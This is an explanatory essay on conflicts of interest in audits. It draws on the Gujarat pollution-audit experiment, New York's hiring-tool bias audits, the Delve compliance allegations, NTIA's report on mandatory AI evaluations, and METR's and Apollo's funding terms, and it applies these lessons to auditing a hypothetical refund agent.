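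Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. The last two rows concern particles in boiler smoke.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
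| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The cluster just below the limit suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. The reform greatly reduced this but did not end it.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the reformed system than under the old one. The result therefore can't be due to more honest firms joining the reformed system.

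About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

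Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They tested all its parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group received the other reforms without it. Better auditors also can't help with the plants that file no audit report, which were about 30% in a given year under either system.

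### What carries over to software agents

The same conflict of interest applies to audits of AI agents. The audited company hired its own auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

Repeat checks could work even better for agents than for factories, because a plant's emissions can change between visits, while a second auditor can grade the same stored run. Suppose the refund agent's auditor wanted to please the vendor, passed 20 of the 52 failed runs, and reported 368 successes out of 400, or 92%. If another firm regraded a random 80 of those 368 runs, it would find about four of the false passes on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. At 12 minutes per run, the regrading would take 16 hours.

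Four disputed runs would not prove dishonesty, since careful reviewers disagree on about one judgement in ten. The second firm should therefore regrade some of the failed runs as well. An honest auditor is likely to make mistakes in both directions, while a lenient auditor will mostly make mistakes that favour the vendor. The pattern would become clearer over several audits.

Other parts of the reform may be harder to transfer to AI agents. Gujarat had numerical limits and a standard way to measure each pollutant. An agent's success rate depends on the definition of success, so an auditor can please a vendor by accepting a generous definition, even if it grades every run honestly. A second firm that checked the runs against the same definition would find nothing wrong.

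Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and it may be hard to find that many firms able to examine an agent's logs, prompts and payment records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems. Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, but the refund agent's vendor may lose nothing from a bad report unless its customers read it and act on it.

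### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Employers also hire their own auditors for the yearly bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports do not prove the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under it.

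In a later search lasting more than a year, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. They cite an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

The audits report an impact ratio for each group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

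Missing data can hide a poor ratio. Suppose an audit reports that a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women is 55 out of 140, and the ratio falls to 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in this way and found that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule. They also criticise audits that combined data without explanation, misused test data or measured something other than how employers use the tools.

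*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, under the rules, auditors largely decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can therefore look for an auditor whose choices suit it, much as a plant in Gujarat could.

The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Fines deter employers only if the city finds violations, and it has seldom found them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 among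 the same companies.

The state auditors called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026) and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department agreed to most of their recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still citing the enforcement gaps in their employment law advice in August of that year.

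### The Delve allegations

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused it of supplying reports that were not backed by real testing. DeepDelver's *Delve* published leaked reports and a spreadsheet as evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central claims, which are that the auditors' conclusions were written before the period under review had ended and that controls were marked as effective without the necessary evidence.

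Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company issues no audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports. It describes the allegedly false evidence as templates that customers must review and complete. It also says customers may choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network.

According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Delve replies that overlap is normal when many companies use the same standard controls. This is a reasonable explanation for the similarity, since one faulty template could spread the same error through hundreds of honest reports. It does not address the claim that conclusions were written early, which an investigator could test by comparing the dates of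 the drafts, the evidence and the auditors' tests.

By Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report to edit before the licensed auditors test the controls, so much still depends on the auditor. If the auditor then signs without much testing, the customer has in effect written part of its own audit report. An auditor who gets work through Delve's network may also want to keep Delve satisfied, even though Delve is not the company under audit.

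WeMoral reports that by August 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator had cut ties with Delve and a class action had followed. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* adds that Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Losing an investor and facing a lawsuit do not prove the allegations. The refund shop can protect itself before there is a verdict by asking its vendor which auditor signed the vendor's SOC 2 report, then asking that auditor how they tested one important control. An unusually cheap or fast audit also deserves questions, because an auditor who offers to grade 400 refund runs for the price of a day's work probably won't read them.

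### Should the law require audits?

Critics of mandatory audits object to the cost, the lack of mature standards, the risk to trade secrets and the false reassurance that a weak audit can give. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, gathered many of these arguments for a report on AI accountability. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) concludes that the law should require independent evaluations where the risk warrants them.

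The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. That is a good answer for a large model developer but not for a small vendor. Another commenter, Protofect, suggested tiers of audit to reduce costs. Limiting an audit to a narrow question also helps. The audit of the refund agent's success rate needed 160 hours of grading, far less work than a review of an entire company.

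HRPA, commenting on employment tools, argued that there were no accepted standards yet for auditing bias. NTIA answers that a legal requirement would itself encourage better evaluation. New York's experience gives HRPA's objection some support, because the city required audits before anyone had agreed on measures that reflect how employers use the tools. The objection is weaker when the audit tests a specific claim. To check whether refunds above $100 had staff approval, an auditor needs the company's records and a clear rule, but doesn't need an international standard for trustworthy AI.

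The software group OpenMined proposed protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without receiving the data itself. This could work for counting unapproved refunds, but it would work less well for an investigation, where an auditor often learns what to ask only after reading the records.

The most serious objection is that a bad audit can falsely reassure people, leaving them worse informed than if there had been no audit. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias, which the law does not require. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) calls for auditors to disclose their scope and methods so that readers can see what a favourable conclusion covers. Disclosure helps only people who read more than the certificate, and it would not have exposed an auditor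 in Gujarat who made up readings while listing the correct method.

Some business groups prefer that companies assess themselves. NTIA accepts that internal assessments were more mature than independent ones in 2024 and that companies have better access to the evidence. BSA, a software industry group, warned that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make them less thorough. But buyers can't check an assessment that stays private, and a company has a reason to be lenient if it publishes the results. NTIA considers self-assessment useful but unlikely to be enough.

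Gujarat had required audits for 13 years before the experiment began, and many of the reports were false. A mandate is therefore worthwhile only if it also changes the auditor's incentives. One advantage of a mandate over a voluntary scheme is that a vendor cannot withdraw because it dislikes its assigned auditor.

### Comparing the remedies

The table lists six ways to make audit reports more truthful.

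| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Companies look for a lenient auditor | There may be too few qualified auditors |
| Pooled fees | Auditors depend on the client for income | The client may still control access to evidence |
| Repeat checks | Nobody would notice a false report | The checkers may collude with the auditors or share their mistakes |
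| Auditor liability | False assurance costs the auditor little | Auditors may limit themselves to safe, narrow conclusions |
| Publication rights | Companies hide or edit bad results | Readers may not find or understand the report |
| Accreditation | Auditors lack the necessary skills | A skilled auditor can still lie |

The Gujarat experiment supports combining assigned auditors, pooled fees and repeat checks, and Duflo and colleagues explain why each measure probably needs the others. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. Without assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. Assigned auditors could not afford to do the work without an adequate fee. The case for accreditation alone is the weakest, because Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates when they filed the false reports.

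No one has run a comparable test of liability for AI audits. One commenter told NTIA that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. This would favour claims such as "No refund above $100 went out without approval". It might also discourage auditors from commenting on broader dangers, where they could more easily be wrong.

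Published audit reports should be easy to find and compare, and they should stay available. Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish a summary on their own websites. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding these documents. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The researchers recommend a central archive and a standard format, which would let a buyer compare this year's result with last year's.

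The refund agent's customers could set up a small version of the Gujarat system without a new law. If 50 shops use the agent, they could pay into a shared fund, have a trade association pick an auditor at random from an approved list, and hire a second firm to regrade 80 of the 400 runs. The audit and the recheck would take 176 hours of grading, or about three and a half hours per shop. The shops' contracts would have to require the vendor to admit whichever auditor the association picks and to let the shops publish the result.

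### METR's funding and confidentiality terms

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, does not charge the companies it assesses. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* describes an earlier, less strict policy under which METR was open to gifts from some of those employees. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so METR does not need income from the companies.

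METR's donations resemble Gujarat's central fund, but nobody assigns METR to a company. Developers decide whether to give it access to unreleased models and internal information, and they give it significant free use of their models for research. A company that disliked a report could refuse to take part next time. METR says its four-company assessment was not designed to provide robust accountability. Donors who give because they fear AI may also be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones. Publishing the evidence and inviting others to repeat the tests would help against pressure from both companies and donors.

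Auditors who get access to confidential information must also protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only the researchers who work on an evaluation may see a model's output. These measures partly answer the objection that outside review would expose trade secrets. But staff may use only public information when they comment on a developer, which limits what the public can learn.

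Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, charges its clients. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. These rules keep a client from paying more for a good result, but a client that dislikes the result can still hire someone else next year. Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly until a better system exists. Its approach may be easier to expand than one that depends on donors, but it leaves more of the original conflict of interest in place.

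Neither organisation's terms provide for routine rechecks of its results by an outsider, like those the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight. A company that cites a METR evaluation as proof of an independent audit would be claiming more than METR did in that statement.
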